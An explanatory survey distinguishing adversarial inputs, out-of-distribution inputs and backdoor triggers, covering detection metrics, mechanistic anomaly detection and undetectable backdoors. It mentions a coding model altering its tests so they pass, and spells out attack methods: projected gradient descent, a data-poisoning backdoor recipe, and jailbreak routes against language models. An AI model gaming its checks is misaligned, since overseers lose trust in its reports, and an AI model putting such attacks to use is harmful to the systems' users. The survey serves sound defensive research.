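# Telling apart adversarial inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and backdoor triggers in deployed models

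## The three kinds of anomaly and how a model comes to fail on each

Developers train a machine-learning model on a fixed set of examples, then deploy it on inputs nobody has checked in advance. Most of these inputs resemble the examples, and the model performs about as well on them as it did in testing. It fails on some inputs, and researchers sort these anomalies by where they come from. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered by search or optimisation so that an unmodified model gives a wrong or forbidden output. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not anyone means harm. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that activates a behaviour someone planted in the model, either during training or by editing its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model computes). An otherwise ordinary input containing a trigger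 is called a triggered input.

Suppose an image classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, including airplane, cat, dog and ship, and it labels three pictures "airplane". The first is a photograph of a cat whose pixels an attacker has changed by amounts too small to see. The second shows a kite, and the training set contained no kites. The third is a photograph of a dog with a small white square in the bottom right corner, and months earlier someone trained the model to label pictures with white squares "airplane".

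The three kinds of anomaly have close counterparts in language models. Suppose a chatbot trained to refuse a certain request complies with three versions of it. One ends in a string of characters that a search program found, another is a translation into a less common language, and the third contains a keyword that someone planted during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes all three routes and uses "jailbreak" as the general term for a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no adversary, though, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs that arise by accident. The careful definitions of out-of-distribution inputs come from a separate literature.

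### Adversarial inputs

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, state the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest change d that alters the label:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

‖d‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change in any single pixel's value. The formula doesn't include the correct label, but attackers start from a picture that the model classifies correctly, so any new label is wrong as long as d is small enough that a person still sees a cat.

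The problem is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues, independently found that it can be solved efficiently with gradients. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In training, the developer uses gradients to compute how to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how to adjust each pixel so that the loss rises.

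The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. They fix a budget S of allowed changes and look for the change within it that raises the loss L most, where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label:

maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d in S

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they let each pixel value move by at most 8 on a scale that runs from 0 to 255. The attack then goes like this:

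1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the original picture.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount, here 2, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2. Mądry and colleagues ran 7 rounds when they used the attack in training and 20 in their hardest test.

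A pixel value that began at 120 can therefore end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four rounds and stays there. An attacker who wants the label "airplane", rather than any wrong label, lowers the loss for "airplane" instead of raising the loss for "cat".

This procedure isn't guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues offer experimental evidence that it comes close. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. In another of their experiments, even a single large gradient step cut a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

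It is less clear why such changes exist. Vassilev and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label but that people do not perceive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered picture often fools classifiers with different architectures or classifiers trained on different subsets of the data. An attacker without access to the weights can therefore build a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the target. The attacker can also query the target repeatedly and use its answers to construct the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

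Attackers on language models can't change a word by a tiny amount as they could a pixel, so they replace one piece of text with another and keep the replacements that help. They often aim to make the model begin its reply with "Sure", after which it tends to comply. The search doesn't have to use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without using optimisation.

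### Out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier can mislabel an out-of-distribution input, such as a photo of a kite, without any attacker being involved. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) attributes this failure to the closed-set assumption, under which developers train and test a classifier as though every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data. The usual classifier builds this assumption into its last step, which produces one probability for each of its ten known classes and makes them add up to 1, with no option for "none of these". If the outline and background of a kite against a blue sky have more in common with the airplanes than with the other classes, the classifier labels it "airplane", sometimes with high confidence.

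*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which the world can differ from the training data. It treats data as pairs of an input X and a label Y with a joint distribution P(X, Y). In semantic shift, new kinds of object appear, such as the kite, whose labels were not in the training data. In covariate shift, the objects are familiar but the conditions are new. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) between training and deployment while P(Y | X), the relation between a picture and its correct label, stays the same. For example, a classifier that labels a ship in thick fog as an airplane has failed under covariate shift, because the correct label is still "ship".

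The distinction matters because the model should respond differently to each kind of shift. Yang and colleagues hold that a model should make no prediction when it faces a new class, while covariate shift mostly serves to test whether a model generalises, since a correct answer still exists. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a single picture, such as one of a kite at night, can show both. Other shifts, such as a change in how common each class is, need not make any individual picture look unusual.

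A good detector should therefore flag the kite but not the foggy ship, provided the model can still recognise the ship. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. Progress towards this ideal is hard to measure because test collections of supposedly unfamiliar pictures often include familiar content. *ClusterMine* cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a popular source of such pictures, overlaps in content with ImageNet, the large photograph collection used as the familiar data in those tests. A detector that treats the overlapping pictures as normal may well be right. Real deployments also involve a narrower range of unfamiliar inputs than benchmarks do. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that a self-driving car may well encounter an unknown type of vehicle but will hardly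 ever encounter a satellite image.

What counts as "the training data" is less obvious for a language model because training has stages. The model first learns from an enormous body of text, and later learns what to refuse from a much smaller one. Vassilev and colleagues describe prompts that fall inside the first distribution but outside the second. For example, the model understands a request in a less common language, but its refusal training may never have covered that language. The prompt is also an attack if someone chose the language to avoid a refusal, but a native speaker may write the same sentence with no such intent.

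### Backdoor triggers

The dog with the white square fails because of something that happened before the photograph existed. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues presented BadNets. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, set out the recipe, which is short:

1. Choose a trigger (the white square) and a target class ("airplane").
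2. Take a small part of the training pictures and stamp the trigger on each.
3. Change the labels of those pictures to the target class.
4. Put them back among the untouched pictures and let the victim train as usual.

If the training set holds 50,000 photographs and the attacker stamps the square on 500 of them, the poisoning rate is 1%. The attacker doesn't need to change the victim's training procedure. The stamped photographs show cats, ships and frogs, all labeled "airplane", and the square is the only feature they share. A network with spare capacity lowers its loss by learning both to classify by content and to output "airplane" when the square is present. Li and colleagues attribute backdoors to this excess capacity to learn.

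A backdoor succeeds when the model gives the correct label on clean inputs and the target class on triggered ones. If G(x) is picture x stamped with the trigger, and y is the correct label for x, the attacker wants a model f for which f(x) = y and f(G(x)) = target for nearly every x. Li and colleagues measure the first condition by accuracy on clean test pictures and the second by the attack success rate, the share of triggered pictures that get the target class. Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, a model that assigns every picture to the target class has a perfect attack success rate, but users would soon reject it. The first condition hides the backdoor because ordinary testing measures only accuracy on clean inputs.

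The square is the simplest trigger, but attackers have also used faint noise blended over the whole picture and, against face recognition, sunglasses. Some attacks leave the labels alone, so a person who inspects the poisoned pictures sees nothing mislabelled, though Li and colleagues note that these clean-label attacks usually work less well. Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Li and colleagues describe an attack that did this to a CIFAR-10 classifier by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that store the network's weights.

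Poisoned examples get into training data because developers seldom gather it by hand. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can place corrupted files on the web and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up. Vassilev and colleagues add that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their contents. Users who download a finished model also risk getting one in which the supplier has planted a backdoor. In language models, the trigger can be a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. Researchers have shown that some backdoors survive both fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

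### Who did what, and what would repair it

| | Adversarial input | Out-of-distribution input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airplane that is not one | Cat with computed noise | Kite, or ship in fog | Dog with a white square |
| What changed | The input | The world that supplies the inputs | The weights, then the input |
| Who acted, and when | An attacker, after training | Possibly nobody | An attacker, before deployment as a rule; later, whoever presents the trigger |
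| Reach of the cause | Usually one input | All inputs from the new source | All inputs with the trigger |
| Repair | Train on attacked inputs; certify robustness | New object: abstain, then collect labels. New conditions: train for them | Clean the data and retrain, remove the backdoor from the weights, or replace the model |

The row on reach has exceptions for both adversarial inputs and backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, each a single pattern of noise that makes a model misclassify most of the pictures an attacker adds it to. Li and colleagues describe backdoors whose trigger differs from picture to picture. A detector will therefore sometimes be wrong if it treats a pattern shared by many inputs as proof of a backdoor, or a pattern unique to one input as proof of an adversarial input.

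Two of the main references appear to disagree about what a backdoor attacker must control, but the difference is mostly one of wording. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. Li and colleagues say in their comparison that the attacker needs control over training but not over the model's use. Somebody does have to put the square into the dog picture, which is control over test data. But this person already knows the pattern and doesn't need to query the model or compute anything, whereas an adversarial attacker has to do both. Some backdoors don't even need anyone to set them off. If an attacker relabels all the green cars in a training set, every green car that later appears in the model's input is a trigger.

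The repairs differ because the faults lie in different places. The best-tested remedy against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which the developer runs the attack during training and teaches the model the correct label for every altered picture. In the notation above, the developer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the attacker has maximised it. This makes the model less accurate on clean pictures. When Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network this way, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, against 95.2% with ordinary training, and 45.8% under the 20-round attack. The figures are from 2017, but Vassilev and colleagues still describe the trade-off as inherent. They list two alternatives that come with proofs. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. Formal verification checks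 mathematically that no change within the budget alters the label, but the computation required limits it to modest networks.

None of that helps with the kite, because robustness to tiny changes does not create a class for kites. The system needs a way to abstain, and then labelled pictures of kites if they keep turning up. Handling the foggy ship requires training pictures with fog in them, or a model that copes without them. Rejecting all foggy pictures would be safe, but it would make the system useless in a foggy harbour.

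Developers address a backdoor by working on the training data and the weights. They can look for poisoned examples and retrain without them, which works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. They can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that sends all pictures to one class, though this generally relies on the pattern being fixed. They can also prune suspicious parts of the network or fine-tune it on clean examples. Blocking the one dog picture does little, because the model will misclassify the next picture with the square in the same way.

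Misdiagnosing an anomaly can make a model less secure. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Weng and colleagues in which adversarial training, the appropriate defence against adversarial inputs, sometimes increased the risk from backdoors. A team that mistook triggered inputs for adversarial ones might therefore strengthen the backdoor.

### How to score a detector

A detector has to flag an anomaly before anyone can identify its kind. It scores each input by how abnormal it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. As a reference for what is normal, it needs a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. For the airplane classifier, this could be a few hundred clean photographs that a person has checked.

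Suppose five normal photographs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four anomalous ones score 5, 6, 8 and 9. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector catches all four anomalies but also flags the normal photograph that scored 7. Its true positive rate is 4 out of 4, and its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 1 out of 5, or 20%. With the threshold at 7.5, it flags no normal photographs but misses the anomalies that scored 5 and 6. Neither threshold is correct in itself, so in practice the operator decides what false positive rate is tolerable, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the trusted set scores above it.

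AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate anomalies from normal inputs without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an anomaly and a normal picture. The anomaly scores higher in all but two of them, where anomalies scoring 5 and 6 are paired with a normal picture scoring 7, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.9.

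Published results are easy to misread for two reasons. First, papers differ on which inputs they count as positives. Jin and colleagues count malicious inputs, as the example does, while Yang and colleagues count normal inputs, so in work that follows Yang and colleagues a false positive is an anomaly the detector missed. Switching between these conventions changes the false positive rate but not the AUROC, provided the scores are also reversed. Second, papers often quote only the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. At a false positive rate of 5%, an operator who sees one anomaly in every 10,000 inputs will get about 500 false alarms for each real anomaly.

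Detection also depends on how well the trusted set matches current conditions. Lee and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet after applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, to both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures. Detectors that relied on statistics from the original training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Those statistics came from clear pictures and no longer separated known objects from new ones once the pictures were corrupted.

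AUROC also does not measure whether a detector can tell the kinds of anomaly apart. If the cat, the kite and the dog all score 9 and every normal picture scores below 5, the detector has an AUROC of 1, but its operator still does not know whether to retrain the model, collect pictures of kites or replace the weights.

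## Unusual inputs, unusual reasons for an output, and cases that fit two definitions

A detector can look for an anomaly in the input or in how the model gets from the input to its output. The kite is an unusual input for any classifier that never saw kites in training. The dog with the white square is a nearly ordinary photograph, and a clean classifier would label it "dog". The anomaly is in how the backdoored classifier gets from this photograph to "airplane". Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag such cases, in which a model gives an output for an unusual reason. The word "mechanistic" refers to the anomaly rather than the detector's tools, so a detector that never looks inside the network can qualify.

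### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a thought experiment. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model holds but does not report.) Several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model accurately predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the predicted pictures can't settle that. A thief could leave a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the model would then correctly predict pictures of a diamond.

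ARC's proposal starts from situations in which the owner is sure that the diamond stayed put. In these, the predicted pictures follow a very specific pattern: every camera shows the same object from its own angle, and the object doesn't move or change. The owner looks for an explanation of how the model produces this pattern, which might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new input, the owner tests whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures stay the same but the explanation fails, because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. It fails even if the fake is a perfect replica, because atoms normally stay in place when disturbances are too small to dislodge them, and the robber caused a huge disturbance engineered to leave no visible difference.

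Let f(x) be a number that measures one property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted set. Suppose f is the airplane classifier's score for "airplane". On trusted photographs, it averages 1 and reaches 9 only when the photograph shows wings and a fuselage. The dog with the square also scores 9, a deviation of 8. If the features that raise the score on trusted photographs account for half a point of that deviation, the other 7.5 points come from something that doesn't make the score vary on the trusted set.

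Nobody yet knows how to do this calculation for a real network. ARC acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of an explanation. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods for taking networks apart identify which internal features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms. Working detectors therefore rely on substitutes. Many measure how far an input's activations lie from those of trusted inputs, and Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how well trusted inputs can account for the output. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many of these substitutes on language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in certain contexts.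 Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

### Measurement tampering

The vault is a case of measurement tampering, in which someone or something interferes with several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a more everyday example, in which developers reward a coding model for passing tests and the model alters the tests so that they pass.

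One of Roger and colleagues' datasets represents the vault as short computer programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, then lets a "protector" and a "robber" act on it. Three checks then test whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest object is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and description, and the robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. All three checks pass although the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the checks pass and the diamond is there.

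The trusted programs use only 29 simple types of action, which the researchers wrote so that they never lead to tampering. The untrusted programs add 76 harder types. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones, and the detector isn't told which are which. It can't separate them by looking for unfamiliar programs, because the real positives can also contain unfamiliar actions. It can't use the outputs either, because both kinds pass the same three checks. A reviewer who can't follow every line would find both the program and the result normal.

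On a fake positive, the model that predicts the checks correctly predicts that all three will pass. A mechanistic anomaly can therefore occur without a wrong output, an attack on the model or a backdoor.

### The two axes

Input and mechanism can each be usual or unusual, which gives four combinations:

| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Usual-looking input | Cat labelled "cat" | Dog with a white square; vault program with faked checks; perhaps the cat with computed noise |
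| Unusual input | New breed of dog labelled "dog"; kite labelled "airplane" for its outline | Kite that drives the network into a state no trusted photograph produces |

The new breed of dog wasn't in the training set, but it is harmless because the classifier recognises its muzzle and ears as it would any dog's. A detector of unusual inputs may flag it, but a detector of unusual mechanisms should not.

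If the classifier labels the kite "airplane" because of its outline, it is using the same process it uses for airplanes, so even a perfect mechanistic detector would miss the error. An operator who wants to catch errors like this still needs an out-of-distribution detector.

The cat's column depends on why adversarial inputs exist. If the noise adds strong airplane features that people don't perceive, it may work through the classifier's usual mechanism. If it instead exploits a quirk that plays no part in classifying normal photographs, the mechanism is unusual. The cat's row is also uncertain, because the image looks ordinary to a person but a statistical test might place it far from any natural photograph.

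### Adversarial inputs and the data manifold

If a program adds computed noise to cat photographs, a collection of its outputs is out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source than the training data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that the term applies poorly to individual images, because a distribution describes how often things occur in a collection. A single grainy cat photograph could come from an attacker or from a cheap camera. Kindermans and Staats ask instead whether an image lies on the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural inputs lie.

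Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial inputs lie from the data manifold. To know exactly where the manifold was, they made their own dataset by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial input, they searched all allowed transformations of the same letter for the nearest picture. The nearest picture was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the attacker's change. The change must therefore have pointed almost straight off the manifold. (A change of size 5 that ended only 3 away from a flat manifold would also have moved 4 along it.) They found the same for a set of handwritten characters, where they estimated the manifold roughly from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours.

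Random noise would also tend to move a picture off the manifold, so being off it doesn't show that an attacker made the picture. Almost any change that ignores the manifold will point away from it, because the letter pictures have 784 pixels and transforming a letter moves its picture in only a handful of independent directions.

Kindermans and Staats tested whether attacks succeed because they move inputs off the manifold of natural pictures. They generated pictures of curves and trained a network on 66 million of them to decide whether a curve crosses itself. It was right on 98.75% of test pictures. An attack that could make small changes to any pixel cut this to 12.86%. They then restricted the attack to the numbers that define each curve, so that every altered picture was still a genuine curve, and recomputed the correct label each time. At its most effective, this attack cut accuracy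 only to 94.8%. The remaining errors tended to be on curves that people also find ambiguous. On this dataset, most adversarial inputs work only because they are off the manifold.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found the opposite on a different artificial problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, pulling the point back onto its sphere after every step so that it never left the manifold, and still found errors. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random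 points were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that errors this rare can be close to nearly everything. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a model that is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, this comes to 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. The bound holds for every model, however it distributes its errors.

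The two results probably differ because the manifolds have different numbers of directions along and off them. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 independent directions along the manifold and only one off it, while the transformed letters have a few along it and hundreds off it. Consistent with this explanation, Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors when they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions. Natural photographs presumably fall between the two.

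Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, looked for on-manifold errors in natural photographs. They approximated the manifold with generative models, which turn a list of numbers into a picture, and attacked by changing those numbers. On CIFAR-10, this cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 91.8% to 3.4%, while an attack on the pixels cut it to 5.4%. A network adversarially trained against pixel attacks kept 50.2% accuracy under those attacks but only 8.5% under the generative attack.

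These figures don't establish that the errors lie on the manifold. Nobody knows the true manifold of natural photographs, and a generative model can produce pictures that lie off it. The generated pictures can also differ from the originals by more than the pixel attack allows, so the two attacks weren't held to the same limit. On handwritten digits, the pixel attack was stronger against an ordinary network. Xiao and colleagues reduced the problem of unequal limits with a second method, which allows only small changes along the directions in which training pictures vary most. Using only the top 500 of 3,072 directions, it cut accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the bottom 500. But changing a picture along common directions can still produce one that isn't natural.

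An adversarial input can stay on the data manifold, although standard attacks mostly move inputs off it in the image data where researchers can check. Either way, the correct label doesn't change, because a picture of a cat with computed noise added still shows a cat. The noise is therefore a form of covariate shift, like fog in a picture of a ship. An out-of-distribution detector that ignored all covariate shift would not flag either picture.

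### Triggers and natural features

The boundary between triggers and ordinary features is just as open to dispute. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the modified dataset was biased towards "cat" whenever a test picture contained a hat. Every poisoned picture showed a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which could easily occur in a dataset nobody had tampered with.

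Some triggers work on models trained without poisoned data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary classifier predict "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could use the ball or the antlers just as they would use a white square as a trigger.

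They argue from these cases that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. The classical theory of corrupted data assumes that clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, so that planted points stand out. We have no comparable description of natural photographs, so existing defences rely on assumptions that an attacker can break. Some assume that pictures containing the trigger form a separate cluster in the network's activations, but attackers have built triggers that avoid this clustering. Others assume that the trigger is small, which fails when the trigger is a larger object such as a hat.

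Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with a given feature when exactly k training pictures contain it. (The output here is the margin by which the model favours the picture's training label.) The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such picture:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

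A feature is strong if adding one more training example of it substantially changes how the model handles that feature. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a good deal with that breed, while one more photograph with grass in it changes little. A trigger has no effect when k, the number of poisoned training pictures, is 0, and it controls the output when all the poisoned pictures are included, so a successful trigger must be strong at some k in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

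They tested the assumption on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each on random subsets of the data. Estimated trigger strength separated poisoned from clean training images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for seven of the attacks, but only 0.61 for the eighth. That attack poisoned 5% of the training set, and at the subset size they used, one more poisoned image no longer changed the output, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets raised the AUROC for this attack to 0.99.

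To turn this into a defence without knowing which pictures were poisoned, they searched for groups of pictures that strongly influence one another, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the training set, and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by a few points at most.

This method needs the training data and enough computing power to train thousands of networks, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it. It also can't show that an attack took place, because a clean training set has a strongest feature too, and the method would remove pictures containing that feature.

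Whether the mechanism is unusual depends on the trusted set. If the set contains deer, the classifier already uses antlers to recognise trusted pictures, so it classifies a frog with pasted antlers as a deer by a usual mechanism. A white square triggers an unusual mechanism, because the classifier doesn't rely on one for any trusted picture. Hats fall in between, and an attacker who chose them could hope that the trusted set contains a few cats in hats.

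### Planted weaknesses and adversarial inputs

A backdoor can also imitate an adversarial input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. To the bank, the altered application would look like an adversarial input. Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences:

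1. A planted weakness doesn't depend on natural ones. Even if an ideal training method produced models with no adversarial inputs at all, a dishonest trainer could supply a model that looks the same but has a misclassified neighbour next to every input.
2. Anyone can search for a natural adversarial input, while using the backdoor requires the key.
3. Proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data doesn't exclude a backdoor, because the trainer can hide it in the random numbers that the algorithm starts from.
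4. The planted weakness needs a smaller change. For inputs with d values, its size is about d^ε for some small ε, against about √d for natural adversarial inputs.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to build a backdoor. One uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key attach a code to a message that others can check but not forge. The trainer treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, then adds a checker that takes over the classifier's output when the signature is valid. This works for any classifier. Someone who can only query the backdoored model will not find any input on which it differs from the original, but someone who reads its code might notice the checker.

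The other construction withstands a full inspection of the weights, but only in certain networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the unmodified training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that set this layer. Distinguishing these numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

Two of the four differences are weaker than they look for this second construction. The trainer activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the version based on lattice problems, an outsider can find stronger adversarial inputs without the key than the trainer can with it. The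 comparison of sizes doesn't rule this out, because √d is a distance within which a typical input almost certainly has a misclassified neighbour, and a particular classifier may have much closer ones.

The undetectability result rules out an efficient general test that certifies a finished model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. It also rules out certifying such a model as robust to adversarial inputs, since a robust model and its backdoored counterpart would look alike. Later work covers networks closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to pretrained image classifiers with many layers, comparing each backdoored model with a slightly noisy copy of the clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues built backdoors for a class of deep networks that even unlimited computing power can't reliably detect.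 These backdoors do the reverse of the one in the loan example, because the key makes very different inputs give nearly the same output.

The result does not settle whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this easier task, in which the defender sees the suspicious input as well as the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the type of model is efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works against every attacker when the models are sufficiently complex.

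The result also doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor that nobody has found. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomised smoothing, which neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise it adds, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains why this method suits adversarial inputs better. The method relies on the model being right about most of an input's neighbours. A natural adversarial input may well meet this condition, but an attacker who controls the weights can make the model wrong about the entire neighbourhood.

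Backdoors from poisoned labels are weaker than cryptographic ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, as with the white square. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the model can't learn a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs triggered inputs, which are often difficult to obtain.

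### Patterns between the two kinds

Universal perturbations are a natural halfway point, because they need no change to the model but work on most pictures, as a trigger does. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, describe a trigger as a universal perturbation to which the attacker has made the model sensitive. They write adversarial inputs, poisoned models and backdoors as one problem. With clean weights θ₀, a set T of pictures to attack and a target class t for each, the attacker solves

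minimise, over θ near θ₀, the average over x₀ in T of [ the smallest L(θ, x, t) over x near x₀ ]

A limit ε sets how far x may move from the original picture x₀. A limit δ sets how much the new weights θ may alter the outputs on other pictures. Different settings give different attacks:

- With δ = 0 and a single picture in T, only the input can change, and the result is an adversarial input.
- With ε = 0, only the weights can change, and the attacker makes the model misclassify untouched pictures of their choice.
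- With one shared change for all pictures and one target class, the result is a backdoor. If δ is also 0, the shared change is a universal perturbation.

A typical backdoor attack fixes the trigger first and then trains the model to respond to it. Pang and colleagues instead alternate between adjusting the input and adjusting the weights. The input changes move the model's output towards the target class, and the weight changes strengthen that response. They found that each kind of change makes the other much more effective, which lets an attacker use smaller or more transparent triggers and avoid detectors built to catch only one kind of change.

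The pattern produced by such an attack differs from an ordinary trigger in degree. Suppose it makes the clean model classify 40% of pictures as "airplane" and the altered model 99%. The pattern is then partly a universal perturbation and partly a trigger. Working out the proportions requires comparing the altered model with a clean one, which the victim may not have.

### What depends on the history of the model

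ARC distinguishes between explaining a model's behaviour by its training and explaining it by its weights and inputs. Training affects the output only through the weights, so in principle the weights and the input are enough to explain any output, though not always enough to identify who caused it.

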